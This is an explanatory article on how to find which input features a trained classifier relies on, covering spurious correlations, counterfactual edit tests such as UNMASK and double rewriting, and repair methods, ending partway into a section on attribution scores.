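# How to find out what a model relies on when it generalizes, and how that reliance fails

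## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

A classifier is a computer program that takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns a label for it. In machine learning, the program learns its rule from a large collection of labeled examples instead of having it written by hand. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels, and the result is a trained model. The goal is generalization, which means giving correct answers on inputs that were not among the examples.

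Some new inputs are in-distribution, meaning they come from the same source as the training data and in the same proportions. Others are out-of-distribution, such as those from another country or another camera. The usual test covers only in-distribution inputs, because practitioners shuffle one dataset and hold back part of it for testing. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) point out in *Invariant Risk Minimization* that data does not naturally come shuffled, and that shuffling it destroys the information about which patterns change from one source to the next.

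So a model can pass the test for a reason that will not hold elsewhere. To check for this, an investigator needs to know which features the model relies on. A feature is a property of an input, such as the shape of an animal or the colour of the ground under it. "Feature" can also mean a direction or unit inside the model that represents such a property.

### The cow and the camel

The standard example is a thought experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues describe. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs can reach low error by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels, but it will then misclassify an easy picture of a cow on a beach.

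*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the labels a commercial image tagger gave to three photographs of cows. The tagger labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For one beach scene, its top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal, and for another, the closest label was "mammal". Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper also reports error rates for a classifier trained on images from camera traps, which are fixed cameras triggered by animals. The classifier made errors on 19.06% of new images from the locations used in training and 41.04% of images from other locations, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping each image to the animal lowered these error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the rate at new locations was still more than double. It is less clear whether the change in background causes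 the extra errors, since lighting and camera type can also change with location.

In the cow and camel problem, the animal's shape is an invariant feature because its relation to the correct label holds in every setting of interest. The colour of the ground is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in training but may not do so elsewhere. Photographs in which the ground agrees with the label (cows on grass, camels on sand) form the majority group, and those of cows on sand and camels on grass form the minority group.

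Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all of these photographs and minimizes the average loss, a number that measures how wrong the answers are. A model can do well on average while relying on a shortcut. If the majority group makes up 95% of the photographs, a model that sorts by ground colour alone is right 95% of the time but gets every minority photograph wrong. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that pooling also hides differences between sources. If 80% of the cows in one country stand on pasture and 90% in another, the link between cow and grass varies with the source, which makes it suspect.

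### Four claims that look alike

A model relies on a feature if its output would change when the feature changed and everything else stayed the same. This is a counterfactual statement. It concerns an input that perhaps nobody ever photographed: the same cow, in the same pose and light, with sand under it in place of grass. People often support it with evidence for something else. All four of the following can sound like "the model uses the background":

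- In the training photographs, grass goes with the label "cow".
- An analyst can tell from the model's internal activations whether a photograph shows grass.
- Replacing grass with sand changes the model's score for "cow" on average over many photographs.
- Replacing grass with sand changes the model's score for "cow" on this photograph.

The correlation between grass and cows is a property of the data and exists before any model is trained. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) give an example from language in *UNMASK*. In MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears as when it does not. This correlation alone doesn't show whether a model uses the word, so Ravuru and Srivastava edited correlated patterns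 out of the inputs and checked whether the predictions changed. Of ten patterns, the language model BERT relied on nine and the related model RoBERTa on six, a difference the correlations could not have revealed because both models had trained on the same data. On a sentiment task, no pattern passed this test for reliance.

Activations are the intermediate numbers that a network computes between input and output, and a probe is a small classifier trained to read some property from them. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a probe's success is evidence that the information is present, but not that the model depends on it. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied an image model that counts shapes. In its middle layers, a probe could read the count with over 90% accuracy from the vector that gathers information about the whole image, yet replacing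 that vector with one from an image with a different count didn't change the model's answer. The count was only weakly readable from the vectors at the positions of the shapes, but replacing those did change the answer. The study used one small model and synthetic images of black rectangles, so it shows that what a probe can read and what a model relies on can differ, but not how often they do.

The average effect and the effect on one input have exact definitions in the literature on causal explanation. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, write them as follows, for a model $f$ and a concept $T$ that changes from value $t$ to value $t'$:

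$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid do(T=t')] - \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid do(T=t)]$$

$$\text{ICaCE} = \mathbb{E}[f(x') \mid x,\, do(T=t')] - f(x)$$

The notation $do(T=t')$ means setting the concept $T$ to $t'$, rather than selecting inputs where it already has that value. The causal concept effect (CaCE) is an average over a population, and ICaCE is the same quantity for one input $x$. The average can mislead about individual inputs. If replacing grass with sand lowers the "cow" score by 0.3 on half the photographs and raises it by 0.3 on the other half, the average effect is zero even though the ground affects the score on every photograph.

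Setting a concept can itself change part of "everything else". Sand reflects more light than grass, so a realistic picture of the cow on sand is also brighter. Gat and colleagues let such changes follow unless the analyst chooses to hold them fixed. Holding them fixed leaves only the concept's direct effect, which is what reliance means in the definition above.

### Why correlation with the label is too weak a definition

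Reliance is a property of the model, but whether a feature is spurious depends on how it relates to the correct label. It is hard to say precisely which correlations with the label should count as spurious. Gardner and colleagues (2021) propose that a word is spuriously correlated unless all labels are equally likely given that word. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) tests this definition on a toy language of restaurant reviews.

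If "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews, they have the same status under the proposal in the sentence "the pizza was amazing". But replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the correct label, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips it. In the toy language, a single number $\alpha$ sets the link between food and sentiment. Half of the reviews are about pizza and half about sushi, and a pizza review is positive with probability $(1+\alpha)/2$, which is 80% when $\alpha = 0.6$. Among reviewers with other tastes, $\alpha$ might be −0.6, which makes the probability 20%. The word "pizza" has no effect on any label in either population, but a model that relies on it does well on reviews from the first population and badly on reviews from the second.

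Eisenstein also gives the opposite case, in which half the positive reviews read "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half the negative ones read "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" and "wasn't" each appear equally often under both labels, so neither word correlates with sentiment, although changing either one reverses the correct label. Any imbalance in how people use negation brings a correlation back, so in real text nearly every word has some. A definition that flags nearly every word does little to help someone find the few that will cause trouble.

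Negation is also a problem for the causal view. A model that treats "not" as a sign of contradiction has learned a bad shortcut, but "not" does change what sentences mean, and a model that ignored it would be worse. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) distinguishes features like this, which the label depends on, from features that have no bearing on the label. It makes sense to require a constant prediction only when a feature of the second kind changes. No statistic computed from the data can separate the two kinds by itself. Eisenstein concludes that defining spuriousness requires knowledge of the task. In practice, the common tests require it too. An invariance test, as *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes it, starts from a property that an analyst already believes is irrelevant.

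### Two stricter definitions

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, define the terms by way of an ideal classifier. Let $\mathbb{D}$ be the set of domains in which the model may have to work, and let $L_D(h)$ be the share of wrong answers that classifier $h$ gives in domain $D$. The ideal classifier is the one whose worst domain is least bad:

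$$h^* = \arg\min_h \max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$$

The features that $h^*$ uses are invariant. The rest are spurious, which means that changing them doesn't change the output of $h^*$. Nagarajan and colleagues justify the worst-case standard by arguing that practical datasets have at most three or four training domains, too few to estimate how probable any new domain is.

A definition in terms of information comes from a quite different field. Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, study models that predict which of several search algorithms will do best at finding the lowest point of an unknown function. They split the model's input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the target that the core part lacks. In deployment it carries none:

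$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(training)}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{(deployment)}$$

The symbol $\perp$ stands for statistical independence. Their experiment fits the definition. Some search algorithms use only the order of the function's values, so stretching the values while preserving their order changes neither the algorithms' behaviour nor the correct prediction. A model trained on all the available features explained most of the variation on the original test functions ($R^2$, which is 1 for perfect prediction, was 0.85), but its $R^2$ fell to 0.23 on the stretched ones. A model restricted to features that stretching cannot alter scored 0.45 on both. The difference between 0.45 and 0.85 is roughly how much the extra information improved prediction on the original functions.

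The information and worst-case definitions disagree about the cow if shape fully determines the label. Once the shape is known, the ground adds no information about the label, even in training, so it is not a spurious feature by the information definition. It is spurious by the worst-case definition because the ideal classifier does not use it. This disagreement matters in practice because, as Nagarajan and colleagues show, ordinary training can put weight on the ground even when shape suffices. An investigator who adopted the information definition could not describe that failure as reliance on a spurious feature. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) gives another definition in current use, under which a feature is spurious if its distribution given the label differs between training and test. The ground is also spurious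 by this definition.

The information definition fits cases where the invariant feature is noisy. Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in which $X_1$ causes $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. When $\sigma^2 = 10$, the best linear prediction of $Y$ puts a weight of about 0.09 on the cause $X_1$ and 0.91 on the effect $X_2$. When $\sigma^2 = 20$, the weights are about 0.05 and 0.95. Dropping $X_2$ would make the training predictions much worse, so training favors keeping it. But only predicting $Y$ from $X_1$ alone gives the same weight, 1, in every environment.

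### A worked example

A classifier computes the score $x_{\text{inv}} + 0.4\,x_{\text{sp}}$ and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. In training, the invariant feature $x_{\text{inv}}$ always equals the correct label, +1 or −1, and the spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ is +1 or −1 and usually agrees with it. Take an input whose label is positive, so that $x_{\text{inv}} = 1$, and vary only the spurious feature:

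| $x_{\text{sp}}$ | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | correct |
| −1 | 0.6 | correct |
| −3 | −0.2 | wrong |

The score changes every time, so the model relies on $x_{\text{sp}}$. Accuracy does not reveal this, because the majority group scores 1.4 and the minority group 0.6. Both are on the correct side of zero, so even worst-group accuracy is 100%. A model that used $x_{\text{inv}}$ alone would have the same accuracy. The two models' predictions start to differ when $x_{\text{sp}}$ falls below −2.5, which never happened in training.

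The failure would occur inside the training range if the weight were larger or the invariant signal were weaker. With a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.4, the score for $x_{\text{sp}} = -1$ is −0.2. With the original weight, if a half-hidden animal gives $x_{\text{inv}} = 0.3$, the score for $x_{\text{sp}} = -1$ is −0.1.

The example also shows a weakness in the worst-case definition. If $x_{\text{sp}}$ takes only the values +1 and −1 across the set of domains, this classifier never errs, so it ties for ideal even though it uses the spurious feature. If the set also includes −3, it no longer ties. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments that set the spurious variable to a million, where even a small fixed weight on it causes large errors. What counts as spurious therefore depends on how large a shift the set of domains allows.

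### What to settle before testing

Whether a model relies on a feature depends on which output is measured, so an investigator has to choose the output first. In the example, changing the background feature $x_{\text{sp}}$ from 1 to −1 lowers the score by 0.8 on every input, but it changes the label only where $x_{\text{inv}}$ lies between −0.4 and 0.4, which excludes most inputs.

The inputs come next. They can be one photograph, a group, or everything the model will receive in use, but they have to include cases where the candidate features don't occur together. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical translation model whose training data contain only male doctors and no men who are not doctors. A unit inside the model becomes active for these sentences and leads it to choose the masculine form in Spanish. The model is biased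 if the unit represents "doctor" but not if it represents "male", and the training data can't show which it is. A sentence about a female doctor might show this.

A claim that a model relies on a feature also needs to state the alternative value used. Grass can be replaced with sand, snow or a flat grey patch, and a model's output may change with one replacement but not another. In the worked example, testing only −1 would have produced no wrong answers.

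The shift that matters depends on where the model will be used. Most people test a reversed correlation, so that all cows stand on sand. That would have been the wrong test for a network that Nagarajan and colleagues trained to tell cats from dogs, because the training data had no visible correlation to reverse. They tinted most of the training images blue and a minority green, with no correlation between tint and animal. When they then tinted every test image green, accuracy fell by at least 20%.

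## Finding candidate features and testing them by editing inputs

Someone who suspects that a model relies on the background can test that directly. Usually nobody has a particular suspect, and an input has far more properties than anyone could test. So the first step is to list candidate features using a method that takes little effort, and the second is to test each one on the model itself. The list can include many wrong entries because the tests will rule them out, but it must include the feature that matters because no later step will recover it.

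### Drawing up the list

The cheapest method is to calculate how strongly each feature goes with the label and start from the top. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, do this for encrypted network traffic, where a classifier has to work out which application sent a packet without reading its contents. They rank the fields of the packets by adjusted mutual information:

$$\text{AMI}(X,Y)=\frac{I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}{\max\{H(X),H(Y)\}-\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]}$$

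Here $I(X;Y)$ is how much knowing the feature $X$ reduces uncertainty about the label $Y$, $H$ is the uncertainty in each of them alone, and $\mathbb{E}[I(X;Y)]$ is the average of $I(X;Y)$ when the labels are shuffled. Subtracting this average corrects for fields with thousands of distinct values, such as timestamps, which look informative even when the labels are shuffled. The score is about 0 for a field that does no better than chance. It reaches 1 only when the field's values and the labels match one to one, so a field with more distinct values than there are labels scores below 1 even if it predicts the label perfectly. A person then checks whether each top-ranked field has any legitimate connection to the application.

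A feature can be a shortcut without scoring high. Wang and colleagues argue that a high score is necessary, though not sufficient, because a shortcut must show some dependence on the label. But the tint in the cat and dog experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues would have scored about zero, and changing it still lowered the network's accuracy. Some features also predict the label only in combination, like "wasn't" and "delicious" in Eisenstein's restaurant reviews, and ranking features one at a time will miss those too.

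The result also depends on which candidate features are ranked. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked single words on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity and for mentions of eight demographic groups. The top ten were all insults, and none named any of the eight groups. After statistical filtering, ten patterns proposed by a language model covered six of the groups.

Another way to find candidates is to train a model on only part of the input. In natural language inference, the task of the MNLI dataset, the first sentence of each pair is the premise and the second is the hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak and colleagues (2018) trained models on the hypotheses alone. If a model does better than chance without the premise, the hypotheses must contain traces of the label. Researchers call these traces annotation artifacts because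 they come from the way people wrote the examples. For instance, someone who has to write a sentence that contradicts the premise can just add "not" or "never".

A result like this shows that the dataset offers a shortcut, but a model that receives both sentences may not use it. Hiding part of the input from the trained model is more informative. In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) did this with multimodal models, which are language models that also accept images. They removed the pieces of the image representation that covered an object and asked the models whether the object was there. The models still answered "yes" at a high rate, so the surroundings alone were often enough to produce that answer.

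Errors are a third source of candidate features. BERT gets about 85% of MNLI's standard test pairs right, but Ravuru and Srivastava report only 62% on neutral pairs with a negation in the hypothesis. This suggests that BERT treats negation as a sign of contradiction. In this case, someone already knew to look at negation. DOMINO (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) searches for such groups of errors automatically and describes them in words. However, a group can be hard for some unrelated reason. The search also finds nothing if the model makes no errors, as with the classifier in the earlier worked example, which makes none on its training range despite a weight of 0.4 on the spurious feature.

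In much recent work, researchers ask a language model to suggest features. Hosseini and colleagues have GPT-4 list 32 things that tend to appear in photographs of a given object. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, show a language model 30 inputs from a task such as hiring and ask what might sway the decision. This takes little effort, but the list contains features that are plausible to a language model, and may not include anything strange. The list also depends somewhat on which model proposes it. When Ravuru and Srivastava replaced GPT-4o with the open model gpt-oss-120b, eight of the final ten features matched, and the new list lacked two that combine conditions on both sentences.

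### Grouping explanations: an experiment with planted shortcuts

An attribution method marks the parts of one input that contributed to one answer. If it marks laughter in one clip that a classifier labelled "applause", that could be a fluke, but laughter is a good candidate if the method marks it in most of thirty such clips. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) used a method called SpRAy to group explanations of image classifiers' answers across many images.

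Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, did something similar for sound, and they planted the shortcuts themselves, so they knew what the method ought to find. They took five kinds of sound from AudioSet Strong, a dataset that records when each sound occurs in a clip, and paired each with a companion sound that naturally goes with it. For each pair they trained one classifier on target clips that all contained the companion and another on clips that never did. They then tested both on clips with and without it. The table gives recall, averaged over the target class and everything else:

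| Target and companion | Trained with companion: tested with it | Trained with companion: tested without it | Trained without companion: tested with it | Trained without companion: tested without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | 0.821 | 0.856 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.762 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.813 | 0.807 |
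| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.829 | 0.829 |

Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned when the classifier trained with the companion did significantly worse without it. By this rule, the classifiers learned four of the five shortcuts, all except the clock. The clips with and without a companion are different recordings, so one set might just be easier, and the last two columns help check for this. The windy bird clips do seem to be easier, since even the classifier trained without wind did better on them by 0.083, nearly half the 0.176 gap for the classifier trained with wind. There was no such difference for liquid.

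To see whether explanations would reveal the shortcuts, they divided each clip into 100-millisecond segments, masked different segments and recorded how the classifier's output changed. They kept the most important tenth of the clip and silenced the rest. Six audio-language models then described what remained, and a language model reduced the descriptions of thirty clips per class to a few recurring concepts. They kept a concept only if at least three of the six audio-language models had produced it.

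The lists included laughter, male speech and "speaking" for three of the four learned shortcuts. For the birds, the list had "continuous sound" instead of wind. No planted sound appeared on the list of a classifier that hadn't learned it.

That's a good result for a small experiment, but the lists also contained other entries. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, they included "crowd noise", "beep" and "explosion". Crowd noise was a real correlation that nobody had planted, since 21 of the 30 clips carried crowd-related tags. "Explosion" was a bad description of applause. An investigator who didn't know the right answer would have had to test these entries, because the list alone wasn't enough to distinguish them.

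### Testing a candidate with matched pairs

The test follows from the definition of reliance. Take an input $x_j$ that has the feature, and make an edited copy $x_j^{\text{cf}}$ that lacks it but has the same correct answer. If $y_k$ is the label that goes with the feature, the paired change in predicted probability is

$$\Delta p_j = p(y_k \mid x_j^{\text{cf}}) - p(y_k \mid x_j)$$

A negative average over many pairs means that the feature was pushing the model towards $y_k$.

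The pairs matter because inputs with a feature differ from inputs without it in many other ways. Hosseini and colleagues don't make pairs. They use an object detector to rank real photographs by how clearly a cue is present, take the top and bottom of the ranking, and ask a model whether it sees the object:

$$\text{gap} = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, cue}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{object, no cue})$$

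Llama 3.2 recognized fire hydrants in 96% of street scenes but only 83% of scenes in unusual settings such as warehouses. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate was 88.0% with the cue and 67.6% without it. Cues also led the models to report objects that weren't there, which GPT-4o-mini did 26 times as often with the cue as without it.

But a hydrant in a warehouse may also be smaller, darker or an unusual type. Ravuru and Srivastava object that this kind of comparison measures correlation, not the cue's causal contribution, which seems right. Hosseini and colleagues also report the cue with the largest gap for each object, and the largest of many noisy gaps tends to be an overestimate. They compared their gaps with a random baseline, so the effects are probably real even if their sizes are inflated.

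An edited pair avoids the problem of comparing different photographs, as long as the edit doesn't change the correct answer. If it does, a perfect model will change its answer too, and the test will wrongly count this as reliance on the edited feature. Someone therefore has to relabel the edited input, preferably without knowing the intended label.

Looking only at significance is also a mistake. With 10,000 pairs whose shifts vary by about 10 percentage points, an average shift of 0.3 points is significant at the 1% level, but hardly anyone would care about a shift that small. A sensible rule requires the effect to be both significant and larger than a minimum size fixed before the test.

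When the model gives a yes or no instead of a probability, the same logic leads to McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use. The test leaves out pairs with the same decision on both versions and compares how many of the rest flipped in each direction. In one of their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on 2,500 loan applications, each in two versions that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, a net difference of about 93 applications, which is too small to notice by reading a handful of decisions.

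They tested seven language models, all from 2025, on hiring, loans and university admissions. In hiring, several models favoured women and candidates with names associated with Black Americans, by about 3 to 5 points. They used only 30 inputs to generate the concepts, then tested each concept on between 766 and 2,500 inputs. To limit chance findings, they divided the 5% significance level by the number of concepts tested (the Bonferroni correction). Still, a third of the biases they detected have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the tests for the weaker ones need repeating. They also kept only factors that the models leave out of their written reasoning, so a concept missing from their results may still affect the decisions.

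### UNMASK, step by step

UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's pipeline for text classifiers, is the most complete example of the procedure. A run on MNLI costs about ten dollars in language model fees.

GPT-4o first reads small batches from 5,000 training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It has to write each pattern as a predicate, a line of code that returns true or false for any input. One predicate checks whether the hypothesis contains a word from a list of negations, and another checks whether the two sentences share more than two words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the code if it doesn't. Of 625 proposals, 172 were left after these repairs and the removal of duplicates. Because each feature is defined in code, every later step can use the same definition without anyone having to judge whether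 the feature is present.

The pipeline next tests whether each predicate is associated with each label. For each pair, it counts examples in a two-by-two table (predicate true or false, label present or absent) and applies Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a table at least this lopsided if the two were unrelated. With 172 predicates and three labels there are 516 tests, of which about 26 would pass at the 5% level by chance, so the pipeline uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false findings among those that pass. An association must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and appear again in the 30% of the data that the pipeline held back. The pipeline then drops predicates that are true of nearly every example or predict too poorly, merges those that tend to occur together, and keeps the ten with the best combined score.

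Before paying for edits, Ravuru and Srivastava screen each feature on counter-evidence examples, in which the feature is present but the correct label is a different one. These are the minority group for that feature. A model that relies on negation will answer "contradiction" too often on pairs that contain a negation and aren't contradictions, so the screen compares two rates:

$$P(\hat{y}=y_k \mid \text{feature present},\, y \neq y_k) \quad \text{and} \quad P(\hat{y}=y_k \mid \text{feature absent})$$

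All ten features passed for both BERT and RoBERTa, so in this case the screen removed nothing.

Then GPT-4o edits examples to remove the feature. The predicate confirms that it is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the old label. If either check fails, GPT-4o gets the reason and tries again. In one original pair, the premise said that both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, and the hypothesis said that neither may because "no one knows" the style. The edited hypothesis says they cannot take this form because the style is unknown, which still contradicts the premise but doesn't use "neither" or "no one".

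A feature counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the probability of its label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with $p < 0.01$ in a paired t-test. The shifts in this table are BERT's:

| Feature | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs | Mean shift (points) | Confirmed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Over 50% word overlap | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | −13.2 | both |
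| Over 40% of distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | −11.4 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none" etc. in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | −8.6 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| "There", "is" etc. in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | −6.8 | BERT |
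| "And" or "but" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
| Opposite absolutes in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always" or "every" in premise, "never" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

The odds ratio was a poor guide to what BERT relied on. Pairs that share more than two words are entailments only 39% of the time, compared with a third of the time for all pairs, so this overlap is a weak clue. Yet removing it changed BERT's predictions the most.

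The feature in the last row has the highest odds ratio, 10.01, but the edit test did not confirm reliance on it in either model. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that a strong correlation in the data need not lead to reliance. That is true in general, and RoBERTa's results on the three features above this one are decent evidence for it. This feature is weak evidence because it appears in only 1% of contradictions and yielded only 27 pairs. Its average shift on BERT was larger than those of two confirmed features. By Ravuru and Srivastava's calculation, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size, so a model may rely on the feature even though the test did not detect it.

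The sentiment task, on which no pattern passed the edit test, served as a control. On two collections of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the pipeline found words such as "terrible" and "superb" with average odds ratios of about 5. Five features on SST-2 and eight on IMDB had enough examples to test, and the average shifts were under 1 point. So the test does not flag a feature merely because it correlates with the label. BERT may still use sentiment words, because an edit that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave something else negative in the text, and a model that reads sentiment words well would barely change its prediction.

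A human reviewer checked 100 edits that the pipeline had accepted and found that 94 preserved the correct label (49 of 50 on CivilComments and 45 of 50 on MNLI). The five MNLI failures were borderline cases, such as changing "never" to "rarely", which softens a contradiction towards neutral.

An error rate of 10% could still matter. If one edit in ten turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and a good model's probability of "contradiction" fell by 60 points on those pairs, the average shift would be 6 points, twice the threshold, even if the model didn't rely on the feature. But RoBERTa received the same edited pairs, and its average shift was less than 3 points on three of the contradiction features. RoBERTa is the better model on this task, so it should have reacted to changed labels at least as strongly as BERT. Label errors therefore probably don't explain BERT's results on those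 three features, but they could still explain its results on the others.

### What repair achieved

The features are code, so they can also sort the training data into groups for repair. Ravuru and Srivastava measured the effect on HANS, a test set from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) for detecting models that infer entailment from shared words. "The judge thanked the senator" and "The senator thanked the judge" contain the same words, but the second doesn't follow from the first. Ordinary BERT scored 52.4% on HANS. It got over 97% of the true entailments right and under 10% of each type of non-entailment, roughly as expected of a model that answers "entailment" whenever the words match.

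The best repair on this task trained the main model together with a small model that sees only the shortcut features, so that the main model learns what the shortcuts don't explain. It also reweighted the examples. This raised BERT's score on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by 4.1 points to 78.6%.

Retraining only the final layer on balanced groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments from 59.0% to 71.8%, slightly above the 70.1% that earlier work had reached with groups labelled by hand. On language inference, the same method did no better than ordinary training for RoBERTa and lowered BERT's worst-group accuracy from 62.1% to 37.9%. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that the shortcuts in CivilComments are mentions of identity, which all point to the toxic label, and that the earlier layers already separate toxic from non-toxic comments well, so the final layer only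 needs different weights. In language inference, they suggest, the shortcuts point to three different labels and involve patterns across both sentences, which a single layer on top of frozen ones can't separate. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

### How the edit test misleads

The most common problem is that an edit changes more than it should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *RATE* with reward models, which score language models' responses and help to train them. They added typos to 30% of the words in film reviews, but only in reviews that began with a vowel. Then they asked GPT-4o to rewrite each of these to begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also fixed the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which made it look as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

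Their solution is to rewrite twice. They have GPT-4o turn the rewritten review back into one that begins with a vowel, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. If $R$ is the reward and $\text{Re}(y, w)$ is response $y$ rewritten to have attribute value $w$, the estimate for a response that began with the attribute is

$$\delta = R(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\text{Re}(y,0))$$

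Both texts are now free of typos and score −5.6 in the example, so the estimated effect of the vowel is correctly zero. The accidental changes cancel only if they don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the reward simply adds to that of the attribute. If GPT-4o shortened reviews when making them positive but not when making them negative, the error would remain in the estimate.

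Reber and colleagues found that length affected reward models' scores much less when they used double rewriting than when they simply compared long and short responses. They suggest that the bias towards long responses that many people attribute to reward models may be mainly an artifact of the simple comparison. Ravuru and Srivastava compared edited texts with originals, so their measured shifts include the effect of any general tidying by GPT-4o. A second edit that put the feature back would have shown how large that effect was.

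It is even easier to go wrong without an edit test. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran their discovery steps on RewardBench 2, a collection of preferred and rejected responses, with no reward model to test. Among the safety prompts, refusing a request for personal information had an odds ratio of 161 for being the preferred response. But refusal may well be the right response to such a request. If so, a reward model that favours it has learned the task. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), by contrast, the researchers filtered their candidates with counterfactuals before acting on them. They began with 50 pairs of responses and ended with six suspected biases. For each bias, they rewrote rejected responses to contain the biased feature without making them better. Training on the new pairs improved three reward models on two tests of bias.

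Features also often occur together, which makes it hard to measure what each one contributes. The edit of the Nepal example removed four of the ten features at once, and the procedure credited all four with the same shift. This was the default in Ravuru and Srivastava, who acknowledge that the result is an upper bound on each feature's contribution. Even that holds only if the features push the same way, since opposite effects would cancel. On CivilComments they also ran a stricter test that removed one feature and kept the others. Removing interjections together with other features had moved BERT by 24 points, but interjections failed the stricter test with a p-value of 0.068. They ran no such test on MNLI. The three overlap features there are nearly one property with three cut-offs, so the nine confirmed features aren't necessarily nine separate shortcuts.

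Some features, such as topic and writing style, are never tested because no predicate can express them. In one subset of RewardBench 2, none of the 95 candidate features was significant, so the subset may contain no shortcuts, or only ones that predicates can't express. The image pipeline of Hosseini and colleagues has a similar gap because it discards cues, such as sunlight, that its object detector can't find. Plain-language instructions can cover more features. Reber and colleagues, for example, have GPT-4o rewrite responses to be more helpful or more complex. But no program can check whether these edits worked, and the researchers judge the quality of the rewrites by reading them.

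Finally, an edited input may be unlike anything the model will meet in use. In one loan application shown by Arcuschin and colleagues, the edit gave an applicant called Miguel Garcia a Hindu affiliation. A bank will see few such applicants, and the model's reaction may not carry over to more typical ones. Removing part of an input can also add something new. When Bolaños and colleagues silenced parts of their clips, the audio-language models sometimes detected a "beep", apparently because music that stops abruptly sounds like one. Real photographs, as in the comparison by Hosseini and colleagues, avoid this problem but bring back the uncontrolled differences that edits were meant to remove. Where both kinds of data exist, it is worth testing on both, because an effect that appears in matched edits and in natural inputs is unlikely to come from a flaw that only one of them has.

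## Explaining a single answer: attribution scores and the model's own account

The edit test starts from a candidate feature and usually needs many inputs, but an investigator often has just one puzzling answer and wants to know what in the input led to it. An attribution method gives each part of the input, such as a word or an image patch, an attribution score for its contribution to the output. With a language model, the investigator can also read the reasons the model writes for its answer. Both methods are quick and good for finding candidate features, but neither reliably measures how much the model relies on them.

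### Occlusion, integrated gradients and Shapley values

These methods all compare the input $x$ with a baseline $b$, an input that stands for the absence of whatever is in $x$. For photographs, the baseline is often an all-black image.

Occlusion replaces part $i$ with its baseline value, leaves the rest alone and records how far the output falls:

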